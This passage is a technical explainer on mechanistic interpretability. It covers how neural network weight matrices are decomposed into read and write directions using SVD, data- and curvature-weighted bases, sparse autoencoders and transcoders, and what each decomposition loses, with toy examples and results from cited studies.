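# Decomposing neural network weights into directions, and what the decomposition loses

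## Weight matrices as sums of directions with strengths

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing a vector, an ordered list of numbers, through a series of steps. Most of the arithmetic is multiplication by weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Between these multiplications, the network applies simple nonlinear functions. Weight decomposition rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, in the hope that a person can describe what each one does. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks.

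A network's weights are not grouped by the job they do. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network could be perfectly accurate, but it would be needlessly long and many of its parts would mix several jobs. Researchers therefore look for better ways to divide the weights, and they have to decide what makes one division better than another.

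### What one piece does

A matrix W with m rows and n columns takes a vector x of n numbers and returns Wx, a vector of m numbers. The simplest matrix that does anything at all is a rank-one piece, which consists of two vectors and a number:

s u vᵀ

Here v has n entries, u has m entries, both have length one, and s is positive. The piece takes the dot product of v and x, which measures how far x points along v, then multiplies the result by s and outputs that multiple of u. So v is the read direction, u is the write direction and s is the strength. The output always lies along u, and any part of x perpendicular to v has no effect.

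Every matrix is a sum of such pieces:

W = s₁u₁vᵀ₁ + s₂u₂vᵀ₂ + … + sₖuₖvᵀₖ

W can be written as a sum of pieces, one per column, each of which reads a single input coordinate and writes along that column. If pieces can read and write along any direction, the smallest number needed is the rank of W. The tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* describes the natural way to think about a matrix as projecting the input onto the read directions, then using the projections as coefficients for the write directions.

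A piece's strength is part of the weights and is the same for every input, whereas an activation, such as the dot product of v and x, is computed for a particular input. A piece with a large strength can contribute nothing to the output on most inputs, because those inputs have no component along its read direction.

A basis is a set of directions with as many directions as the space has dimensions, and every vector has exactly one set of coordinates in it. A dictionary is a set of directions that may have more directions than the space has dimensions, in which case many combinations of its directions give the same vector.

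### One matrix, many splits

Collect the write directions, with the strengths multiplied in, as the columns of a matrix U, and the read directions as the columns of V. The sum above is then UVᵀ. Now take any invertible k × k matrix R and slip it in together with its inverse:

UVᵀ = U R R⁻¹ Vᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ)

The columns of UR are new write directions and the rows of R⁻¹Vᵀ are new read directions, up to rescaling, but W is unchanged. Rabanser, Shchur and Günnemann (2017), in *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning*, call this the rotation problem and illustrate it with an example from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman tried to explain students' test scores by a small number of hidden abilities. Janzamin, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors*, work through a simplified version, in which a table of scores is the sum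 of a verbal piece and a quantitative piece. They then split the same table a second way, with different verbal abilities for the students and different quantitative demands for the tests. Both versions give the same scores, so we can't tell from the scores which student has the better verbal ability.

The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, can be split into pieces in more than one way. One split has a piece that reads and writes the horizontal direction and a piece that reads and writes the vertical one. Another split uses the two diagonals instead. The input (1, 0) activates only the horizontal piece in the first split, but it activates both pieces in the diagonal split, at about 0.71 each. The number of pieces an input uses therefore depends on the split as well as the matrix.

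*Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2016) states that a low-rank decomposition of a matrix is essentially unique only if the rank is one or extra conditions are imposed. The most familiar condition is that of the singular value decomposition, which requires all read directions to be perpendicular to one another, and all write directions likewise. This determines the pieces when the strengths are all different and none is zero. But the decomposition imposes this condition, and nothing in training requires a network's mechanisms to meet it.

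*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) deliberately loosens the conditions by allowing more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, to capture networks that carry out more computations than they have dimensions. This makes the ambiguity worse, because one can now add any piece together with its negative without changing the sum. Choosing among the possible decompositions therefore requires information beyond the weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses activations to narrow the choice, since the weights alone do not specify which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses.

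### The matrices inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, and at the end an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token.

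An MLP layer consists of neurons, each with a read direction and a write direction. A neuron resembles a rank-one piece, except that it applies a nonlinear function between reading and writing. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Because this function acts on each neuron separately, rotating the neuron axes changes what the network computes, so interpretability researchers say the neurons form a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the stream along with every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything.

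Attention layers move information between token positions through several heads in parallel. Each head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, which determine where information comes from. The score between positions i and j is xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, and a softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. A value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O determine what information moves. The head applies W_O W_V to the vector at the source position and adds the result at the destination.

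Only the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V affect the behaviour, so the trained network itself has the freedom to insert R. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore treats the two products as the canonical description of a head. Many models use rotary position encoding, which reduces this freedom because it rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, shows that R can then only rotate and rescale within each of the two-dimensional planes on which the encoding acts, whereas without the encoding it could be any invertible matrix.

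A layer affects later layers only by adding to the residual stream, so one can also multiply the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one. The entries of the product, called virtual weights, are the effective connections between the two layers. Elhage and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each layer, arguing that it can be folded into the neighbouring weights except for a scaling factor that varies with the input.

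### Features, superposition and the two spaces

To give a direction meaning, which the decomposition alone does not do, researchers use the idea of a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues found the word "feature" hard to define, and in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) they considered three working definitions without committing firmly to one. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's value.

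Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Space in the residual stream is limited. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers typically outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1.

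Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features on two perpendicular axes. Rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but the feature directions still do not overlap, and rotating back restores the original. The paper therefore defines superposition in terms of feature directions, which must overlap while still allowing a single decoder to recover every feature to within a stated error.

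Features belong to activation space, which has one dimension for each number the network computes at a given stage. A point in this space gives the values of those numbers for one input. Parameter space has one dimension for each weight, and the trained network is one point in it. Braun and colleagues look for mechanisms in parameter space because gradient descent, the training procedure, works by changing the weights. A rank-one piece connects the two spaces because it is a vector in parameter space, with zeros for all the weights outside its matrix, and its read and write directions lie in activation space.

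### Three features in two dimensions

A network small enough to check by hand shows how these ideas fit together. It takes three features x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), squeezes them into two dimensions with a matrix W, and tries to recover them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx)

The columns of W are three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). This is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues without its bias term. They trained networks of this form on features that were usually zero, and training sometimes produced triangles like this one. In the linear version, which has no ReLU, storing more features than the model has dimensions never helps.

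W is exactly the sum of three pieces, each of strength one, where piece i reads feature i and writes wᵢ. But W has two rows and rank two, so two pieces are enough. In one such pair, the first piece reads along (1, −0.5, −0.5) and writes horizontally, and the second reads along (0, 0.87, −0.87) and writes vertically. Each has strength √1.5, or about 1.22. Because these strengths are equal, even the singular value decomposition of W is not unique.

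Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of the two-dimensional vector with each wᵢ. Any two different columns of W have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature affects the readings of the others.

| Input | In two dimensions | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

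With one feature present, the ReLU removes the negative leakage and the feature is recovered perfectly. With two features present, each is recovered at half its value. With all three present at equal values, the directions cancel, and Shi and colleagues note that no decoder could distinguish that input from an empty one. The scheme is therefore useful only when features rarely occur together.

Real features are often correlated, which changes how networks arrange them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), networks with a ReLU learned to store twelve features with a cyclic pattern of correlations. With few hidden dimensions, they arranged the features in a circle, where much of the interference reinforces the signal. With six or more, they used pairs of opposite directions, as in the original toy model. A triangle might also reflect meaning. *Spectral Superposition* (2026)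 gives the hypothetical example of a model that places "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in one plane because of how the three relate. The geometry of W does not show which of these reasons produced an arrangement.

### Four ways to lose something

If the pieces add up exactly to W and all of them are kept, the decomposition loses nothing, and the network computes what it did before. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) calls pieces that add up to W parameter-faithful. Losses come from what people do with the pieces afterwards, and the three-feature network is enough to show each kind of loss.

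The damage from dropping a piece depends on how the matrix was split. If the third of the three pieces is removed, the network returns zero for feature 3 but still recovers features 1 and 2 perfectly when either occurs alone. If the vertical piece of the two-piece split is removed instead, the network still recovers feature 1, but features 2 and 3 both produce (0, 0.25, 0.25) and can't be told apart.

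Many splits reproduce W exactly, including the two-piece and three-piece splits, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them, which makes the choice between them harder to notice. An input with only feature 2 present activates one piece in the three-piece split but both pieces in the two-piece split. A researcher using the two-piece split might therefore report a mechanism that "compares feature 2 with feature 3". Braun and colleagues, who use this kind of network as a test case, count one piece per feature as the correct answer. They rely on more than the matrix, since they know which features the network had to recover and that these features rarely occur together.

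Ignoring the nonlinear steps gives a different error. The matrix WᵀW has −0.5 in every position off the diagonal, so reading it as a wiring diagram would suggest that each feature suppresses the other two. On single-feature inputs, the nonlinearity removes this suppression before it reaches the output. On (1, 1, 0), however, the suppression halves both active values, so the off-diagonal entries cannot be deleted. Ignoring the nonlinearity can also hide information that is present. Shi and colleagues store two features in a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature however rare the features are, so a linear test would suggest that half the information is missing. A readout with a ReLU explains nearly all the variance when the features are rare enough.

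Finally, many methods choose their pieces using a sample of inputs, so they can choose badly if the sample is unrepresentative. The method in *FlexRank* (2026), for example, picks low-rank pieces that minimise the output error on activations from a calibration dataset. If feature 3 never occurred in such a dataset, dropping its piece would add no error on the sample but would lose the feature on any later input that contained it. A sample can also include every feature but miss their combinations. Suppose every input in the sample has exactly one feature present, with a positive value. Replacing the whole network with a direct copy of its input would then match every output, although the copy skips the network's compression into two dimensions. Such a replacement is not mechanistically faithful, because it reproduces the behaviour without going through the same internal steps. The two differ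 on the input (1, 1, 0), where the copy returns (1, 1, 0) and the network returns (0.5, 0.5, 0).

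## Bases computed directly from a weight matrix

The singular value decomposition (SVD) is a natural first way to choose pieces because it uses only the weight matrix. Its strengths, called singular values, are ordered from largest to smallest. Its write directions, the left singular vectors, are perpendicular to each other, and so are its read directions, the right singular vectors.

### How the decomposition works

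One can build the pieces one at a time. The first search covers all inputs x of length one and finds the input v₁ whose output Wx is longest. That output has length s₁ and direction u₁. Each later search covers only the length-one inputs perpendicular to every v already found, giving v₂, s₂ and u₂ and so on, until W sends all remaining inputs to zero. The strengths s₁, s₂, … come out in decreasing order because each search covers fewer inputs than the one before.

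The write directions turn out to be perpendicular, even though the search only requires this of the read directions. Tilting v₁ slightly towards v₂ changes the squared length of the output at a rate of 2(Wv₁)·(Wv₂). If this rate were not zero, tilting one way or the other would lengthen the output, and v₁ would not have been the input with the longest output.

Truncation means keeping the first k pieces and dropping the rest. The result is the best rank-k approximation of W, in the sense that no other matrix of rank k has a smaller sum of squared differences from W's entries. To see why, note that a matrix of rank k reads only a k-dimensional space S of inputs. Among the matrices that read only S, the closest to W is the one that projects the input onto S and then applies W. Its squared error is

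s₁²(1 − c₁) + s₂²(1 − c₂) + …

where cᵢ is the squared length of the projection of vᵢ onto S. Each cᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most k. The error is therefore smallest when the k largest strengths have cᵢ = 1 and the others have cᵢ = 0, which happens when S contains exactly the first k read directions. The error that remains is the sum of the squares of the dropped strengths.

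This result concerns the entries of W. It extends to the network's outputs only if the inputs vary equally in every direction and without correlations, which guarantees that the average squared error in the output equals the squared error in the weights. Real activations vary far less evenly, so the two errors can differ.

### Reading singular vectors as words

*The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) used singular vectors to interpret image networks. Later that year, two researchers applied the idea to GPT-2 language models. From the MLP matrices and the attention product W_O W_V, they took the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream and multiplied each one by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They read the highest-scoring tokens as a description of the direction.

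Many of the lists had an obvious topic, especially in later layers, whereas lists from random matrices had none. One attention head had separate directions for fire and for ice. The list for the first direction often contained only very common tokens. The labels depended partly on who assigned them. When the researchers labelled directions by hand, the weaker ones were harder to interpret, but this pattern disappeared when GPT-3 did the labelling, and GPT-3 tended to invent themes for unrelated words. Deleting the "fire" direction made the model less likely to produce "fire" where the text called for it, but deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's behaviour more broadly, apparently because many layers do similar work.

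*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies the same idea to the unembedding matrix. Each piece of the decomposition reads one direction of the final residual stream and raises or lowers the score of every token, so the token lists come from the weights alone. A token list is weaker evidence of what a direction does when the matrix is in an earlier layer. It shows the effect the direction would have if it went straight to the output, but later layers also read from the residual stream and can use the direction differently.

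Directions do not have to be perpendicular to produce token lists. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) rotates a neuron's weight vector to find directions whose token scores have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens score far above or below the rest.

Another option is to describe a direction by the activations it responds to. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, do this with automated interpretation, and study ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. They treat each head as a channel that passes information between two tokens only if the tokens together activate a matching pair of directions in W_QᵀW_K and the source token also activates a read direction of W_O W_V. To measure how much information a word carries, they inserted 800 words into 150 questions and recorded how far each word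 moved the model's answers from the average. More informative words had larger projections onto the read directions of W_O W_V. This correlation across words does not show what any single direction is for.

### Selecting directions with masks

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested which singular directions a task needs. They decomposed every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, after adding the bias terms to the matrices, and gave each direction a mask value between 0 and 1. They then trained the mask values, with the weights frozen, to minimise

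KL(original output, masked output) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The second rewards masks that switch directions off.

The experiments used three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with the right name. In the greater-than task, it must produce a number larger than one given in the text, and in the pronoun task, it must produce "he" or "she".

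| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss on the greater-than and pronoun tasks as minimal. That fits the pronoun task, but the exact-match score on the greater-than task is 0.33, which is hard to call a minimal loss even though the task accepts many different numbers as correct.

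In the MLP matrices and W_O W_V, a direction with a mask value of zero still receives an activation, taken from a corrupted prompt that differs slightly from the original and has a different answer. The direction can therefore still supply whatever the two prompts have in common, such as their grammar. The experiment supports the conclusion that a few directions carry most of the difference between the prompts, but it does not show that the network could do the task with only 9% of its directions.

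The learned masks gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping the same model's strongest directions or a random selection. In head 9.6, which earlier work had described as copying names, the seventh direction separated names from actions, with average scores of +3.5 and −4.4. The 28th direction responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention, and the first direction responded mainly to the text's opening token. This suggests that a single head has several functions. In the pronoun task, replacing the gender directions' activations with those typical of the other gender reversed nearly all the model's predictions, but only when the researchers also amplified the directions well beyond their trained strengths, by a factor of 20 in one set of tests. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match the model's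 subroutines.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026) applies SVD to MLP matrices without training any masks. It treats each piece as a "detector-effector unit", in which one singular vector detects an input pattern and controls how much of an output vector the layer writes. It measures how much each unit contributes to a prediction. On GPT-2 models, this identified the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second model to imitate the first. The paper stresses that the method stays faithful to the original weights, but this is true of any decomposition whose pieces sum to W. An MLP also has a nonlinear function between its two matrices. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) avoids this complication by studying layers that have no such function.

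### Why attention directions can match features

Nothing in the definition of SVD mentions features, so it is surprising that singular vectors ever match them. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, explain how this can happen in W_QᵀW_K, which determines where a head attends. The decomposition writes the attention score between a query token r and a key token t as

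score = s₁(r·u₁)(v₁·t) + s₂(r·u₂)(v₂·t) + …

Here both singular vectors are read directions, one for each token, and a term is large only when each token activates its own direction.

They added an attention head to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with 20 features in ten dimensions. They trained it to reconstruct the features and also to attend whenever one particular feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. The trained matrix had a single large strength, and its two directions matched the two features. Franco and colleagues then proved that, for a head with this target, the trained matrix has rank one, with directions proportional to

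Σ_X⁻¹x and Σ_Y⁻¹y

where x and y are the two feature directions, and Σ_X and Σ_Y describe how the full sets of query and key features spread through the space. If the features spread evenly, these matrices are multiples of the identity and the match is exact. If they are uneven, the singular vectors tilt away from the features.

The result also held for a head with 20 feature pairs to detect, in a model with 100 features and 50 dimensions. During training, the features that mattered to the head became perpendicular to the others because this reduced interference in the reconstruction. This helped the result hold, as did the targets, which fell in equal steps from 26 to 7 across the pairs and so kept the strengths distinct. When there were more feature pairs than head dimensions, some features had to share directions, but most singular vectors still matched a feature.

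Real features are uneven, and Franco and colleagues measured how uneven they are in GPT-2. As a stand-in for the features, they used directions from a sparse autoencoder, which is a trained dictionary of activation directions. They then gave the toy model fixed features with similar unevenness. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which is far better than chance. But a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, so deleting a singular direction that far from a feature would leave much of the feature in place.

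In a real model nobody knows the true features, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment instead. If a head attends because of a few features, a few terms of the sum should account for most of the difference between the attended token's score and the average of the others. They studied heads that earlier work had linked to indirect object identification in Pythia-160M, a small open model with saved training checkpoints. One to four singular directions usually accounted for the full difference, and the number fell during training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the strengths removed the effect, so a few large strengths can't explain it. The numbers were similarly small in most cases for GPT-2, but some heads in Pythia needed many more directions.

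A weakness of the count is that it can leave out large terms if they cancel, because it is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches or exceeds the difference. The test also shows only that few directions matter on a given input, not what those directions represent.

### Where singular vectors fail

SVD's directions must be perpendicular, which is a problem whenever a network's own directions overlap. For example, a matrix might be the sum of two pieces of strength one, where the first reads and writes p = (1, 0) and the second reads and writes q = (0.6, 0.8). SVD instead gives a piece along p + q with strength 1.6 and a piece along p − q with strength 0.4, neither of which is an original piece. If we keep only the stronger one, the inputs p and q give exactly the same output, so truncation has merged the two features.

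SVD also gives no more components than the rank of the matrix. In GPT-2 Small, W_QᵀW_K has a rank of at most 64 in each head, so if a head uses superposition to distinguish more than 64 features, SVD can't give each feature its own singular direction.

Equal strengths leave the directions undetermined, as in the three-feature example, where no choice of singular vectors recovers the three features. When strengths are nearly equal, a tiny change to the weights can rotate the directions substantially. For example, the matrix with 1.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular vectors along the two axes, and changing both zeros to 0.01 rotates them by about 32 degrees. A token list based on such directions could change too, although the space they span together would be stable.

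Finally, SVD ranks pieces by strength (their singular values), regardless of how much the network uses them. Suppose one piece has strength 10 and typical activations of 0.01, while another has strength 1 and typical activations of 1. The first usually contributes 0.1 to the output and the second contributes 1, but truncation would drop the second before the first. Franco and colleagues found something similar in Pythia, where the largest contributions to attention often came from the pieces with the smallest strengths.

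### Small strengths that matter

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, examined this more systematically. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range in which the strengths of a large random matrix fall, so strengths outside that range are a sign of training. Some matrices in the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama had strengths both above and below this range. The singular vectors at both ends overlapped much more strongly than those in the middle with the directions in which the layer's inputs varied most.

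A small strength can be something the network has learned. A random matrix with unequal numbers of rows and columns has no strengths close to zero, so a strength becomes very small only if training reduces it. The piece can still affect the output if the activations along its direction are large.

Staats and colleagues ranked the directions of each matrix in Pythia by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and removed one group at a time from all matrices of a given type. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the strongest group did the most damage. But in the MLP matrices, removing the weakest group did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

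Their other experiment fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the weakest tenth of the directions before fine-tuning barely affected the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works largely through these directions. They also warn that truncating a model could undo its alignment training, although they did not test this. The difference in accuracy could instead arise because fine-tuning repaired the damage from the earlier removal, while no training followed the later one.

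*The Path Not Taken* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. It defines the principal weights as the entries that are largest in a low-rank approximation of the matrix. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict, whereas supervised fine-tuning tended to change them. This seems to conflict with Staats and colleagues' conclusion about fine-tuning, but the two results could both be right because individual matrix entries are not the same as singular directions. Either way, a method that keeps only the strongest directions could miss what a model learned in later training.

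### Weighting the weights by data

One remedy is to measure the error on the inputs the layer receives. Let A be the average of xxᵀ over a sample of input activations x, so that each entry of A is the average product of two input coordinates. The eigenvectors of A are perpendicular, and each eigenvalue is the average squared activation along its eigenvector. If B approximates W, the average squared output error is the sum of the squared entries of (W − B)A^½, so errors count for more along directions where activations are large.

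*AI Engram* (2026) uses this kind of weighting to isolate the part of a matrix that handles chosen data, such as something a developer wants the model to forget. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) gives its formula as

W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

where Σ⁺ describes the activations on the chosen data, Σ⁻ describes those on the other data, and † is a form of inverse that also works when some directions are unused. In the simple case where the two tables have the same eigenvectors, the formula multiplies what W does along each one by the chosen data's share of the activity there. If 90% of a direction's squared activation comes from the chosen data, W⁺ takes 90% of the weight along it. Subtracting W⁺ then amounts to a single training step on forgetting, under certain approximations.

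*AI Engram* also hypothesizes that edits like this can be combined in any order. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* points out that *AI Engram* reports no sequential edits to the same model. Order could matter because removing one part changes the activations that reach later layers, which changes the tables used to compute the next edit.

### Weighting the weights by curvature

Activations show which directions are strongly active, but not whether the network's predictions depend on them. Curvature adds this information by measuring how sharply the loss, the quantity that training minimises, rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A full curvature table for a matrix with a million weights would have a trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates it with two much smaller tables, A and G. A contains the average product of each pair of activations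 at the matrix's input. G does the same for the gradients at its output, which measure how much the loss responds to each output coordinate.

Let vⱼ be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and let uᵢ be those of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ. One can then write W exactly as

W = the sum over all i and j of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Unlike SVD, this decomposition pairs every write direction with every read direction, so a matrix with m rows and n columns has mn pieces. The estimated curvature along a piece is λᵢμⱼ, which is large when inputs often activate its read direction and the loss is sensitive to its write direction.

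Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this basis to look for memorised text. A memorised example on its own has sharp curvature, since a small change to the weights can break the recitation. But different examples have sharp curvature in different directions, so each of those directions is nearly flat when curvature is averaged over a large dataset. A mechanism that many inputs share keeps its curvature in the average. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected memorised text to depend on low-curvature directions.

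They estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens and edited OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose training data is public. In two MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, they kept the highest-curvature pieces until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The ranking uses λᵢμⱼ without the coefficient Cᵢⱼ. By the usual second-order estimate, deleting a piece raises the loss by about ½Cᵢⱼ²λᵢμⱼ, so ranking directions by how sensitive the loss is to them is not quite the same as ranking pieces by how much their removal would raise the loss.

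The edit cut exact recitation of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which played no part in tuning the edit, recitation fell to 16.1%. A competing method that trains on examples of text to forget cut recitation to 6.0% on the passages but only to 60.0% on the quotations. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

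Plain SVD truncation did about as well in this model, with recitation at 3.0% on the passages and 17.5% on the quotations, and a perplexity of 22.5. The curvature basis had a clearer advantage on the quotations in the smaller 1B model, where it cut recitation to 27.7%, against 39.6% for SVD. It also did better in an image classifier that had memorised deliberately wrong labels. Both edits reduced the memorised answers from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the curvature edit raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 67.8% for SVD.

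### What survived the removal of low-curvature directions

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited 7B language model on a range of tasks.

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

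The edit could damage one ability and leave others nearly intact. On a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. The model lost the most accuracy on rare facts. Its accuracy on which person runs which company fell by 78% relative to the original, while its accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points.

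Activations gave some independent support for this pattern. Before any edit, inputs for arithmetic problems activated the low-curvature directions, relative to the high-curvature ones, more strongly than ordinary text did. Questions with a supplied text activated the low-curvature directions much less than memorised passages did.

Merullo and colleagues do not conclude from this loss that the model memorises arithmetic instead of calculating, since the low-curvature directions could equally contain a precise mechanism that few inputs use. Averaged curvature is also low for anything that rarely occurs in the text used to estimate it, whether memorised or not, so a sample with much more arithmetic might move the same mechanism up the ranking. This model does lose arithmetic under this edit, but whether the directions involved count as "low-curvature" depends partly on the choice of data.

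*CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same basis for the opposite purpose, placing new edits in low-curvature directions to preserve a model's existing abilities. If rare facts and arithmetic depend on those directions, an edit could damage them while barely changing the average loss, unless the sample contains enough examples of them to raise the curvature of those directions.

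## Weights rewritten between features, and the spurious connections that result

Singular vectors and curvature directions are perpendicular, so there are never more of them than the space has dimensions. A network that uses superposition has more features than dimensions. To give each feature its own direction, researchers learn a dictionary from the network's activations. They then multiply the weights by these directions to find how strongly each feature is connected to every other.

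### Learning the features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce activation vectors while using only a few directions at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained such autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

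x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length one, fᵢ is the feature's activation, and b and bₑ are learned constants. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features. Where several combinations of features would give the same vector, the penalty favours those that use few of them. Bricken and colleagues preferred this simple method to more powerful ones partly because a powerful algorithm might recover features that the network itself can't access.

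A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network. Following a feature through an MLP layer still means going through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt might show that it activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames do the same or whether the Polish feature always has this effect.

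Their solution is a transcoder, which imitates the whole MLP layer instead of reproducing activations at one point:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

A transcoder has the same form as an MLP layer, but it is much wider and only a few of its features are active at once. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output TC(x) and the MLP's output, where x is the input to the MLP layer, plus a penalty on the feature activations z. Row i of W_enc is the read direction of feature i, and column i of W_dec is its write direction. These vectors need not have length one, so their lengths reflect how strongly the feature reads and writes.

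### The table of virtual weights

When a transcoder feature is active, it adds a multiple of its write direction to the residual stream. A feature in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own read direction. The direct contribution of feature i to feature j, before the ReLU, is therefore

zᵢ × (eⱼ · dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the write direction of the earlier feature and eⱼ is the read direction of the later one. The activation zᵢ depends on the input, but the dot product doesn't, and it is the virtual weight. If an attention head carries the information from one token position to another, the virtual weight is eⱼᵀW_O W_V dᵢ, and the head's attention to the source position multiplies it as well. All of these can be written as one table,

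V = E M D

in which the columns of D are the write directions, the rows of E are the read directions and M is the product of the matrices in between. For the direct path, M is the identity. Replacing dᵢ with a token's embedding shows which words activate a feature directly.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether such connections are informative by interpreting features in GPT-2 Small without looking at the text that activated them. For one feature, they traced contributions back to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in citations, and the hidden text did contain examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". However, they used activations on the hidden prompts as well as the weights to decide which connections to follow.

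The transcoder is only an approximation, and it leaves an error at each token:

e = MLP(x) − TC(x)

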